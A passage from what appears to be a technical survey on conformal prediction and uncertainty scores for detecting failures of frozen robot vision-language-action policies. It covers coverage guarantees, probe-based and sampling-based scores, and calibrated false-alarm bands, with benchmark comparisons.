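The nearest thing to a positive result comes from Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*. They consider a user who receives a trained model but, perhaps for data-protection reasons, no labelled data. Their method runs the model on unlabelled inputs, treats its predictions as if they were the true labels, and then calibrates as usual. If the model's accuracy is at least $1-\beta$, the resulting prediction sets satisfy

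$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha - \beta .$$

This does not contradict the two-worlds argument, because the known accuracy rules out every world in which the model is wrong more often.

To prove this, let $\hat Y$ be the model's prediction for a new input. The calibration scores and the new score all use predicted labels, so they are exchangeable, and the rank argument puts $\hat Y$ in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The prediction is wrong with probability at most $\beta$. The set can miss the true label only if it misses $\hat Y$ or $\hat Y$ is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\alpha+\beta$.

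Flechsig and Pilz give a longer argument, and one of its steps is faulty. Their Lemma 2 concerns pairs of scores $(U, V)$, where $U$ is the score of the predicted label, $V$ is the score of the true label, and $U \ge V$ in at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of cases. According to the lemma, the threshold computed from the $U$ values is at least as high as the one computed from the $V$ values, with probability at least $1-\beta$.

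Suppose $V$ equals $U$ except on a share $\beta > \alpha$ of inputs, where $V$ is very large. Take $\beta = 11.3\%$, $\alpha = 5\%$ and 1,000 calibration inputs. About 113 of the $V$ values are then very large, and the $V$ threshold is one of them as long as there are at least 50. The $U$ threshold is therefore almost certainly lower than the $V$ threshold, but the lemma bounds the probability of this at 11.3%. The lemma's proof is wrong because it selects a pair after sorting the data and then treats it as chosen in advance. The theorem still holds because the short proof doesn't use the lemma.

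Their worked example shows how little the method adds. They train a random forest on data from 6,000 people to predict one of four classes (normal-weight women, overweight women, normal-weight men and overweight men) from height and weight. They use another 1,000 people for calibration and 3,000 for testing, with $\alpha = 5\%$.

| Quantity | Labelled calibration | Calibration on predictions |
|---|---|---|
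| Guaranteed coverage | 95% | 83.7% |
| Observed coverage | 95.1% | 86.8% |
| Lowest class probability that enters the set | 0.174 | 0.575 |

The model's estimated accuracy was 88.7%, so the guarantee is $95\% - 11.3\% = 83.7\%$. Calibration on the model's predictions gave a probability threshold of 0.575. Two classes can't both exceed it, so every prediction set contains one class or none. For one woman of normal weight, very close to the limit for overweight, the model assigned a probability of 0.264 to her true class and 0.625 to "overweight woman". Her set included both classes when calibration used true labels, but only the wrong class when it used predictions.

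Reporting the model's top prediction gives coverage of at least $1-\beta$, which is better than $1-\alpha-\beta$. The unlabelled data therefore add nothing to the accuracy that the user must know beforehand. For numerical predictions, they have no effect. When the score is distance from the prediction, the method gives every calibration input the same score, which is the error margin the user assumed, so the output is the prediction plus or minus that margin.

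For a robot policy, the simplest outcome predictor always outputs "success", and its accuracy is the policy's success rate. At 55% success, the theorem guarantees 50% coverage on a question with two possible answers. Measuring the success rate also requires rollouts with known outcomes. The example has the same problem, since Flechsig and Pilz estimated the 88.7% from the true labels of the 1,000 calibration people, which were enough for ordinary calibration.

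In *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration*, Mazuelas (2025) tested calibration on predicted labels with a different score, on nine standard datasets. The target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage ranged from 62% to 88% and came close to the target only where the classifier was already very accurate. Mazuelas's own method weights the possible labels of the unlabelled examples so that these examples become statistically indistinguishable from the labelled training set. Its coverage was 89% to 91% on eight of the datasets and 85% on the ninth, which has 26 classes.

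That method needs the labelled training set, drawn from the same distribution as the new data. For failure prediction, the equivalent would be a set of the policy's own rollouts with outcomes. Even if a user has the demonstrations, they can't replace these rollouts, because they record what people did, not when the policy fails. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score (2025)* adds unlabelled examples to a small labelled calibration set to make coverage less variable, but it still needs the labels.

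### A guarantee for each situation

Once the user has outcomes, a marginal guarantee becomes possible, but it lets all the errors fall in one situation, such as the dim warehouse corner. Coverage in each situation separately means that

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ and every distribution},$$

where $x$ is everything the robot observes before it starts and $Y$ is the outcome.

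*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful procedure can meet this requirement when $x$ varies continuously and the outcome is a number, such as the distance by which a robot misses its target, because the prediction sets must have unlimited length. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that when the list of outcomes is finite, each possible outcome must appear in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With two outcomes, the answer is therefore again "success or failure" with probability at least $1-2\alpha$.

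The reason is that a camera image practically never repeats exactly, so the user has no outcome data for any single situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that again compares two worlds. Pick any situation $x$. The second world is the same as the first except that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, the robot meets exactly $x$ and fails. In this second world $x$ does recur and always ends in failure, so a valid procedure must include "failure" at $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But $n$ calibration rollouts contain one of the added cases with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and otherwise the two worlds produce the same data. In the first world, therefore,

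$$P\big(\text{failure} \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - n\varepsilon .$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the last term disappears. The same argument works for "success".

The theorem shows that a procedure that is valid for each situation in every world is uninformative in every world where $x$ is continuous. This includes ordinary, well-behaved worlds, where one might expect a good procedure to give precise answers.

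The usual workaround is to assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. Under smoothness conditions, Lei and Wasserman obtain coverage that approaches the target in each situation as the amount of data grows without limit. The assumption is strong for robots, because contact can change the outcome abruptly. A gripper that closes two millimetres further left may miss the handle.

### Guarantees for groups of situations

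A weaker requirement, used in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), is coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group of situations that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases. A crude way to meet it is to calibrate for marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. Even if all the errors fall in one group of size $\delta$, the error rate in that group is at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$.

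With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the marginal false-alarm rate is 0.5%. This raises the minimum number of successful calibration rollouts from 19 to 199, and the higher threshold catches fewer failures. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical outcomes, no method that covers all such groups can produce meaningfully shorter sets than this crude approach.

The difficulty is that "all" groups include bizarre collections of unrelated situations. Barber and colleagues show that useful sets are possible when the family of groups has a low VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide up in every possible way. The VC dimension must be well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, which for $\delta = 10\%$ is only about 2 with 1,000 calibration rollouts and about 12 with 10,000. Balls in $d$-dimensional space have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so balls around an object's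 position on a table have a VC dimension of 3. A policy's internal encoding may have a thousand dimensions, which would put the VC dimension of its balls far above both limits.

In practice, the user fixes a short list of groups in advance, such as types of object or levels of lighting, and calibrates a separate threshold for each group on that group's rollouts alone. Exchangeable rollouts remain exchangeable within a group, so the rank argument applies to each group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces (2026)* applies it in robotics. Vovk's version also allows groups defined by the outcome, so calibrating an alarm only on successful rollouts gives a group-wise guarantee.

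Every group needs enough rollouts of its own. Four types of object under three kinds of lighting make twelve groups, and a 5% false-alarm rate in each requires at least $12 \times 19 = 228$ successful rollouts. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that a minimum also applies when the user bounds an expected loss. Suppose the worst possible loss is 1, the target is 5%, and a robot has completed 10 rollouts on wet floors without any loss. The guarantee still requires the most cautious setting, because if exactly one of 11 exchangeable rollouts is harmful, the chance that it is the next one is $1/11$, or 9.1%, which is above the target. This limit applies to every deterministic rule that uses only the group's own rollouts, though pooling data from other groups could avoid it.

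Groups that overlap need fewer rollouts than a full set of combinations. A user may be content with a guarantee for each type of object and for each kind of lighting, which makes seven groups instead of twelve. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, calibrate all of them together, for independent data. Coverage in each group $G$ then satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)} .$$

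With seven groups and 2,000 calibration rollouts, coverage for a group that makes up a quarter of cases exceeds the target by at most 1.4 percentage points. With 500 rollouts, the upper limit on coverage is above 100%, so the method may be far too cautious.

A simpler option is to calibrate each group separately and use the highest threshold among the groups a situation belongs to. The false-alarm rate then stays within the target in every group, though the alarm misses more failures. This also works for a property the robot can't sense, such as whether a cup is dry or oily. A user who has calibrated on each kind can apply the higher threshold to every cup, and the false-alarm guarantee holds for both.

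## Which uncertainty scores can a frozen policy supply?

A conformal false-alarm guarantee holds even for a random score, but an alarm is useful only if its score tends to be higher in failed rollouts. The usual measure of this is ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A random score has an AUC of 50%, and a score that ranks every failed rollout above every successful one has an AUC of 100%.

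A score with a respectable AUC can still make a weak alarm, because the alarm threshold must be set where few successes exceed it. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of successes and failures follow two normal distributions with the same spread. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a score with an AUC of 62% catches 11% of failures, and one with an AUC of 78% catches 29%. Catching 75% of failures requires an AUC of about 95%.

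The scores below differ in what they need besides the policy. All of them also need successful rollouts to set the threshold.

| Needed besides the policy's actions | Score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probability or entropy | The policy spreads its probability over many tokens |
| Repeated sampling | Spread among sampled action chunks | Chunks for the same observation differ |
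| Overlapping chunks | Consistency between successive chunks | The new plan contradicts the previous one |
| Weights | Disagreement under perturbed weights | Small changes to the weights change the action |
| Weights of a flow-matching policy | Flow-field uncertainty | Nearby paths from noise to action do not converge |
| Labelled rollouts and internal activations | Probe on activations | The activations resemble those of failed rollouts |
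| Labelled rollouts | Probe on emitted actions | The actions resemble those of failed rollouts |
| Demonstrations and internal activations | Kernel variance | The observation is far from all demonstrated ones |
| A second trained policy | Velocity-field disagreement | The two policies generate different actions |

### Scores from the policy alone

OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, outputs an action as seven tokens, six for the movement of the gripper and one for opening or closing it. For each token it assigns probabilities to 256 possible values. The entropy of token $d$ at step $t$,

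$$H_{t,d} = -\sum_{v} p_{t,d}(v) \log p_{t,d}(v),$$

is high when the probability is spread over many values.

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) averaged this entropy over whole rollouts on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. The AUC was 84.5% on LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picks up a bowl from various places, but only 46.8% on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. Many failed rollouts had low entropy at most steps and a brief spike near the moment of failure, which averaging hid. Scoring each rollout by its highest single value did even worse, because successful rollouts also contain short, harmless spikes.

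A compromise, averaging within 70-step windows and keeping the highest average, raised the AUC on LIBERO-10 to 69.9%. Giving extra weight to reversals of direction, the gripper and vertical movement raised it to 83.8%. But Tang and colleagues tuned the window and the weights on rollouts with known outcomes, so the improved score no longer comes from the policy alone. Settings tuned on LIBERO-Spatial gave an AUC of 71.5% on LIBERO-10.

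A policy without usable token probabilities can still produce several action chunks for the same observation, and their variance or entropy serves as an uncertainty score. Sampling repeatedly slows the robot down. In the tests for *SAFE*, π0 took about 1.5 times as long to draw ten samples as to draw one, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, took 2.2 times as long.

Samples can also agree when the policy is wrong. They all come from the same weights, so if the policy learned a wrong habit in training, every sample may repeat it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes such a habit in one rollout, where π0.5 picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had stood in training, although the plate had been moved. Across twelve sets of altered LIBERO tasks, sample variance detected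 failures with an AUC between 48.4% and 94.8%. The lowest value came from a set in which objects had moved and the policy failed in 79% of rollouts.

Token probabilities can mislead in the same way. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) reports an AUC of 44.9% for OpenVLA's token confidence on LIBERO-10, so confidence tended to be slightly higher on failed attempts than on successful ones. Fine-tuning the policy on labelled rollouts raised the AUC to 73.3%, while task success fell from 58% to 55%. A user who has to keep the base policy frozen cannot use this method.

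Another approach compares each plan with the previous one. If a policy outputs $h$ actions, carries out $m$ of them and then plans again, the two chunks overlap for $h-m$ steps. STAC, introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), draws many samples at both times and measures the statistical distance between the two sets over the overlap. The hypothesis behind it is that a policy in a familiar situation anticipates what its actions will do and has little reason to change its plan. A cheaper version uses one chunk each time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compute it as

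$$c_t = \frac{1}{(h-m)\,d} \sum_{i=0}^{h-m-1} \big\lVert a_{t+i \mid t-m} - a_{t+i \mid t} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_{j \mid t}$ is the action planned at time $t$ for time $j$, and $d$ is the number of values in an action.

This score requires the chunks to overlap. Lee and Har's robots executed every chunk in full, so there was no overlap to compare. For policies that output single actions, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares samples drawn at neighbouring time steps. A policy that steadily pursues the wrong goal is still consistent, so the original STAC system also uses a vision-language model to monitor task progress.

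Lee and Har try to get at missing knowledge by changing the weights. They create nearby versions of the policy by adding a small random matrix to some of its weight matrices $W$:

$$W^{(k)} = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\, P^{(k)} \big(Q^{(k)}\big)^{\top} .$$

Here $P^{(k)}$ and $Q^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to $W$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. The original policy and four altered copies then generate a chunk from the same starting noise, and the score is the variance among the five, averaged over all $h$ actions and their $d$ values:

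$$u_t = \frac{1}{h\,d} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_k \big[ a^{(k)}_{i,j} \big] .$$

If training has firmly fixed the policy's response to an observation, small changes to the weights should hardly alter it. The altered copies are only a stand-in for the networks that training could have produced. Over 6,000 rollouts in the twelve sets, Lee and Har report an average AUC of 86.6% for this score, against 81.4% for the variance of ordinary samples and 84.3% for their entropy, but the entropy was ahead on six of the sets.

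The score is sensitive to the strength $\sigma$. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on a real arm, where 0.3 lowered the AUC to 40%. Lee and Har chose the real-world value using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, so in practice this score also needed some failures.

For flow-matching policies there is a further option. Such a policy turns noise into an action chunk by following a velocity field $v$. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, stop at a point $r$ along the way, with $r=0$ for pure noise and $r=1$ for the finished chunk, and compute

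$$U(r) = \frac{(1-r)^2}{r} \big[\, h\,d + (1-r) \operatorname{div} v \,\big] .$$

The divergence $\operatorname{div} v$ is negative where neighbouring paths converge, which makes $U$ small. The experiments use $r=0.9$ and estimate the divergence with random probes. On the hardware tested, producing an action chunk took 68 milliseconds without any score, 204 with this score and 583 with the entropy of 20 samples.

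Because the score describes only the neighbourhood of the chosen action, it is less affected by harmless differences between samples. In a task where the robot puts two moka pots on a stove, samples differed in which pot it takes first, which raised the sample entropy considerably but the flow-field score only modestly. Ben-Ami and colleagues used the score to decide how many actions to carry out before planning again. On altered LIBERO tasks, this raised success to 49.2%, from 47.2% with a fixed number of actions. They did not test the score as a failure alarm, although it was higher in the later stages of failed rollouts. Since it measures the spread within one fixed network, it presumably misses confident errors, as sample-based scores do.

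### Probes trained on labelled rollouts

SAFE's detector is a probe, a small network that reads the activations of a large one. Let $e_j$ be the activations in the policy's last layer at step $j$. A network $g$ with one or two layers turns them into a number, the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and the score adds up the results so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \operatorname{sigmoid}\big( g(e_j) \big) .$$

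Training raises this score in failed rollouts and lowers it in successful ones. It requires only one label per rollout and leaves the policy unchanged. A second version replaces the sum with an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps.

Huang and colleagues' probe takes four inputs for each new chunk: the consistency error $c_t$, the chunk's overall magnitude, the elapsed time and an encoding of the instruction. Magnitude is included because oversized corrections often precede failure. The probe has about 24,000 parameters and doesn't need activations, so it could monitor a policy that runs on a company's server and returns only actions, provided the user has labelled rollouts to train the probe.

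It is less obvious why activations should contain information about failure, but a result in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) suggests a reason. Probes trained to estimate task progress did better when they read π0.5's activations than when they read those of ordinary vision-language models. The proposed explanation is that learning to predict actions gives a network internal representations that better reveal when the robot is getting into trouble.

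### SAFE's comparison on unseen tasks

SAFE tested its probes and the competing scores on tasks that were absent from the probes' training data. On LIBERO-10, it used OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and held out three of the ten tasks. In SimplerEnv, which simulates scenes from well-known real-robot datasets, it used a reproduction of π0 on two robots with four tasks each, and held out one task per robot. The results are averages over three random choices of held-out tasks.

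| AUC on unseen tasks (%) | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's best probe | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| Cosine nearest neighbour | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Consistency, one sample | n/a | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| Variance of ten samples | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| STAC, ten samples | n/a | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
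| Maximum token probability | 53.8 | 69.4 | n/a | n/a | 61.6 |

The score in the last row depends on the least probable token in each action, despite its name. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the current activations to stored activations from successful rollouts, minus the distance to those from failed rollouts, so it needs the same labels as the probe.

The means cover different sets of columns, so comparing them directly exaggerates some differences and hides others. In the two settings with tokens, SAFE's probe averages 77.0%, about 15 points above the token score. In the three settings where the consistency score applies, the probe averages 5.9 points more than that score (79.5% against 73.7%). The nearest-neighbour score matches the probe's average in the first two columns, and most of the gap between their overall means comes from SimplerEnv, where each split has only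 one unseen task per robot.

The scores in the middle of the table need no labelled failures, and some did better than the probe. The variance of ten samples was slightly better for π0 on LIBERO, and STAC was better for π0-FAST. But STAC's AUC for π0 was below 50%, and a user without labelled rollouts can't know in advance which score suits a particular policy.

SAFE also ran π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks. SAFE's best probe again ranked first, followed by a nearest-neighbour score based on Euclidean distance.

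These figures use the highest score in the whole rollout, so an alarm raised after the failure still counts as a detection. The sum in SAFE's formula can also only grow, so longer rollouts tend to get higher scores, and failed attempts often run until the time limit. To stop the robot before something breaks, a user needs to know how the scores perform early in a rollout.

### Better early warning in 2026

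Huang and colleagues computed the AUC from the first quarter of each rollout. They used five combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, four of them with unseen tasks, and trained all probes on 50 rollouts per task. On the unseen tasks, their action probe averaged an AUC of 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for SAFE's best probe. The nearest-neighbour score fell to 53.5%, little better than chance.

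The one-sample consistency score, which needs no labels, averaged 68.3% in the three of these settings where it applies and beat SAFE's probe in two of them. A score trained on labelled rollouts can therefore do worse on new tasks than a simple formula. Huang and colleagues attribute this to activations that mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so the probe partly learns what its training tasks look like.

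Results were less favourable on a real humanoid robot. A probe trained in simulation judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE's probe and 1 for the consistency score. One of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right at least 12 times, whatever the mix of successes and failures. The test was hard because it used a different robot without retraining, and its results depended on the transferred thresholds as well as the scores.

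In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) combine both kinds of input in a logistic regression. It uses features of the actions so far, a compressed average of the activations, and the type of change in the scene, such as different lighting or a moved camera. They ran OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks under seven types of change and held out one task at a time. After 60 actions the AUC was 85.0%, higher than for Huang and colleagues' probe or SAFE's when retrained on the same rollouts. Without the activations it was 79.1%.

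A probe can also learn from more precise labels. SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as "failure", including those after the cup has fallen. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, suspected that a probe trained this way learns what a failed scene looks like, which helps little with prediction. They train only on the steps before the failure. On unseen tasks, this improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned competitor. The method requires a person to mark the moment of failure in every failed rollout. Their dataset contains 3,180 annotated rollouts.

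### Scores that need demonstrations or a second policy

The modern forms of distance to data and ensemble disagreement show what the missing demonstrations or a second policy would be worth.

Keller and colleagues' kernel variance measures how well the demonstrations cover an observation. Let $z$ be the policy's encoding of the current observation and $Z$ the list of encodings from the demonstrations. The similarity of two encodings is

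$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2} \right),$$

which is 1 for identical encodings and falls towards 0 over a distance set by $\ell$. The score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z, Z)\,\big( K + \lambda I \big)^{-1} k(Z, z),$$

where $K$ contains the similarities among the demonstrations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Far from every demonstration the score is close to 1, and at a demonstrated observation it is close to 0. The matrix inverse keeps many near-identical demonstrations from counting as separate evidence.

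This score ranked whole tasks by difficulty about as well as a two-policy ensemble, but ranking attempts within a task was much harder. When Keller and colleagues scored the first observation of each attempt, the better version of their score had an AUC of 61% within tasks, compared with 55% for the ensemble. Much of the difficulty came from chance. Differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no score computed before an attempt begins can predict that part. With deliberately altered images and instructions, the AUC within tasks rose to 79% for the kernel variance and 75% for the ensemble.

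Velocity-field disagreement, the ensemble score in that comparison, comes from Römer and colleagues. Two flow-matching policies start from the same observation. The first one turns noise into an action, passing through intermediate points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and at each point the score compares its velocity with the one the second policy would choose:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{1-r_i} \big\lVert v^{(1)}(x_i) - v^{(2)}(x_i) \big\rVert^2 .$$

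Here $r_i$ is the progress from noise to action at point $i$, always below 1. The full score averages the expression over several starting noises and over both orders of the two policies. Under ideal conditions, the expression equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and evaluating it doesn't require computing likelihoods.

As a failure alarm, the score reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best competitor reached 64%. Römer and colleagues also replaced the second policy with a copy of the first with random noise added to its weights. On a real arm, this lowered balanced accuracy only from 73% to 68%, and it needs nothing beyond the frozen policy's weights. These results and Lee and Har's make adding noise to the weights the most promising substitute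 for an ensemble, if the user can find a suitable noise level.

### Unfamiliar situations that turn out well

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of 1,400 rollouts with altered scenes or instructions. Their detector of altered inputs had an AUC of 94.5%, but even a perfect detector would have flagged all 1,400 rollouts, so as a predictor of failure it would have raised a false alarm in the 54% that succeeded.

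Römer and colleagues found the same weakness in two detectors of unfamiliar observations, although both had access to the policy's training data. The detectors raised false alarms on 42% and 46% of successful rollouts, compared with 19% for velocity-field disagreement. A plausible reason is that two policies can agree on the right action even in a scene absent from their training data.

The size of the score does not reliably indicate the harm either. Among the changes that Keller and colleagues' score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made the policy fail every time. Changes to the arrangement of objects were harder to detect but lowered it by about 40 points. One version of the score completely missed a three-centimetre error in the reported position of the gripper, because that error barely changed the encoding it used.

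### The policy's own successes as a reference set

A user without demonstrations can still run the policy, keep the successful rollouts and measure how far a new observation is from the observations in them. Lee and Har tested two detectors of this kind. One groups the encodings of the stored observations into clusters and measures the new encoding's distance to the nearest cluster centre. The other, random network distillation, trains a small network on the stored encodings to match the output of a fixed random network, and its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar encodings.

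The detectors used 50 successful rollouts from the unaltered tasks as the reference for each LIBERO suite. They averaged 62.5% and 73.6% on the twelve altered sets, well below the 86.6% for disturbed weights. The ranking changed on a real arm with a single task, where the reference was 20 successful rollouts with a green cup and the test used a black one. Random network distillation had the highest AUC of the five scores, 94.8%, compared with 86.2% for disturbed weights. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely related when the robot has only one task, though the test had only 50 rollouts.

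Their experiment shows that successful rollouts can serve as a reference set, but it doesn't compare them with demonstrations for the same score. It is therefore an inference that they could replace demonstrations in the kernel variance. The formula would work unchanged, since it uses only encodings, but a high score would mean "far from where the policy has succeeded" instead of "far from what the policy was trained on". This may be an advantage for a failure alarm, because with demonstrations as the reference, aimless play also counts as familiar. But a task that the maker covered thoroughly and the user never tried would look unfamiliar, and the score would no longer show which demonstrations are missing from the training data.

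The user has to collect the reference rollouts in addition to the calibration set. Lee and Har's real-world test used 20 successful rollouts for each.

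## What do calibrated failure alarms promise?

With most published failure alarms for learned robot policies, the user calibrates a score on successful rollouts only. The alarm sounds when the score in a new rollout exceeds a limit that varies during the task. This guarantees a bound on false alarms. To bound missed failures, the user has to calibrate on failures instead.

### Building the band

Functional conformal prediction treats a rollout's whole curve of scores as one data point and draws a band around the typical curve. This keeps harmless peaks, such as the jump at gripper contact, from setting the threshold for the whole rollout. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the user follows these steps.

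1. Divide the successful rollouts at random into groups A and B.
2. Average the scores of group A at each time step to get the mean curve $\mu_t$, and choose a width profile $w_t$ from group A alone.
3. For each rollout $j$ in group B, find the largest excess over the mean curve, in units of the profile:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_t}{w_t} .$$

4. With $n_B$ rollouts in group B, let $h$ be the $k$-th smallest $D_j$, where $k = \lceil (n_B+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
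5. During use, raise the alarm as soon as the score exceeds the upper edge $\mu_t + h_t$, where $h_t = h\,w_t$.

Once group A has fixed the mean curve and the profile, the values $D_j$ from group B are exchangeable with the value from a new successful rollout. The rank argument then gives

$$P\big( s_t \le \mu_t + h_t \ \text{ for all } t \;\big|\; \text{success} \big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Only group B counts towards the minimum of 19 rollouts for a 5% rate, so a band needs more successes than a single threshold.

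Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use two width profiles. One is constant, so the upper edge runs parallel to the mean curve. The other sets aside the most extreme rollouts in group A and takes the largest remaining distance from the mean at each step. This makes the band wide where successes differ and narrow where they agree. (Their appendix prints the difference in $D_j$ with the opposite sign, which would measure dips below the mean and could not support an upper limit.)

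Replacing a constant threshold with a band can speed up detection. Xu and colleagues did this for STAC, the score that compares successive action plans. On a simulated task in which the robot fits a square nut onto a rod, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. Successful rollouts took about 151 steps, so the constant-threshold alarm usually came after a successful rollout would have ended.

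The band works best when all successful rollouts have similar timing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives the example of a robot that grasps an object only on the second attempt, which shifts all its later scores relative to the mean curve. A constant threshold may suit such tasks better. Rollouts of different lengths also need padding, because the user can compute $\mu_t$ only for steps that enough rollouts reach.

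### A band that misses every failure

Suppose a robot picks up a cup in three phases. In successful rollouts, the mean score is 1 during the approach, 4 at contact and 1 during the lift. With $w_t = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the upper edge of the band is 1.5 during the approach, 4.5 at contact and 1.5 during the lift. A score of 3 during the approach is above the band and triggers an alarm, but it would not exceed a single threshold near 4.5.

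Now suppose the policy fails only by closing the gripper beside the cup and lifting nothing. Without contact, the score stays at 1. The alarm misses every failure, and its false-alarm rate is still at most 5%, as guaranteed. A band with a lower edge would catch this failure, but no band catches a failure whose scores look like those of a typical success.

An attempt is no less likely to fail when such an alarm stays silent. If 20 of 100 attempts fail, and the alarm sounds in 4 of the 80 successes and none of the failures, then 20 of the 96 silent attempts fail. That is 20.8%, slightly more than the 20% failure rate across all attempts.

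### Three detectors

Xu and colleagues call their detector FAIL-Detect. Its most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a flow-matching network $f$ that learns to turn observations into random noise. For an observation $o$, a noise sample $z$ and a position $r$ between 0 and 1, training aims for

$$f\big( o + r(z-o),\, r \big) \approx z - o .$$

For a new observation, the detector takes a single step, $\hat z = o + f(o, 0)$, and uses $\lVert \hat z \rVert^2$ as the score. Xu and colleagues interpret this score as a density estimate. A familiar observation should map to typical Gaussian noise, and a large $\hat z$ is improbable under that distribution.

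The one-step formula suggests that the score instead measures the network's prediction error, much as random network distillation does. At $r = 0$ the network receives only $o$, so its best prediction is the average of $z - o$ over all noise samples. If the noise is independent of the observation, this average is $-o$, and a perfectly trained network would give $\hat z = 0$ for every familiar observation.

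The network learns from the policy's demonstrations. A user who has only the base policy would have to train it on successful rollouts instead.

FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, already uses rollouts in this way. It combines two scores and raises an alarm only when both exceed their limits. The first applies random network distillation to the policy's encoding of the observation. The second measures the entropy of sampled action chunks. For each future step, FIPER divides the space of predicted gripper positions into cells and computes the entropy of the samples' distribution over the cells, then sums these entropies over the chunk. If half the samples fall in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right, the entropy for that step is one bit, however far apart the cells are. Variance would grow with that distance, so two valid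 routes that are far apart would register as high uncertainty.

Requiring both scores to trigger the alarm preserves the guarantee. The action score alone would trigger it in at most a share $\alpha$ of successes, and a joint alarm can occur only in those cases. If either score could trigger the alarm, each would need a limit of $\alpha/2$.

The third detector is Ward and colleagues' world model for two-armed robots, which scores a run by the model's uncertainty about upcoming camera images. They tested it on cable handling in a data centre, where the main failure was a dropped cable. A technician controlled the robot remotely in these runs, so the results do not show how well the detector catches a learned policy's mistakes. They also tested it with a learned policy in simulation, but caused the failures by recolouring the object or reducing its friction.

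| | FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | FIPER, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* | World model, Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four simulated; towel folding and spill cleaning on a real robot | Three simulated; rope folding and chair pushing on real robots | Cable handling on a real robot |
| Data for training the score | The policy's demonstrations | Successful rollouts of the policy | 83 successful human-controlled runs, including validation |
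| Successes for calibration | 70 to 693 in simulation, 12 to 23 on the real robot (group B only) | 50 per simulated task, 10 per real task | 7 |
| Target false-alarm rate | 5% | 1% to 10%, averaged | 15% |
| Observed false-alarm rate | Close to 100% in some changed real settings | 16% with the conformal band | 12.1% |
| Detection | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation, 74% on the real robot | 72% of failures | 95.1% of failures |
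| Time of alarm | On average before a typical success ends | After 47% of the maximum length | Not measured |

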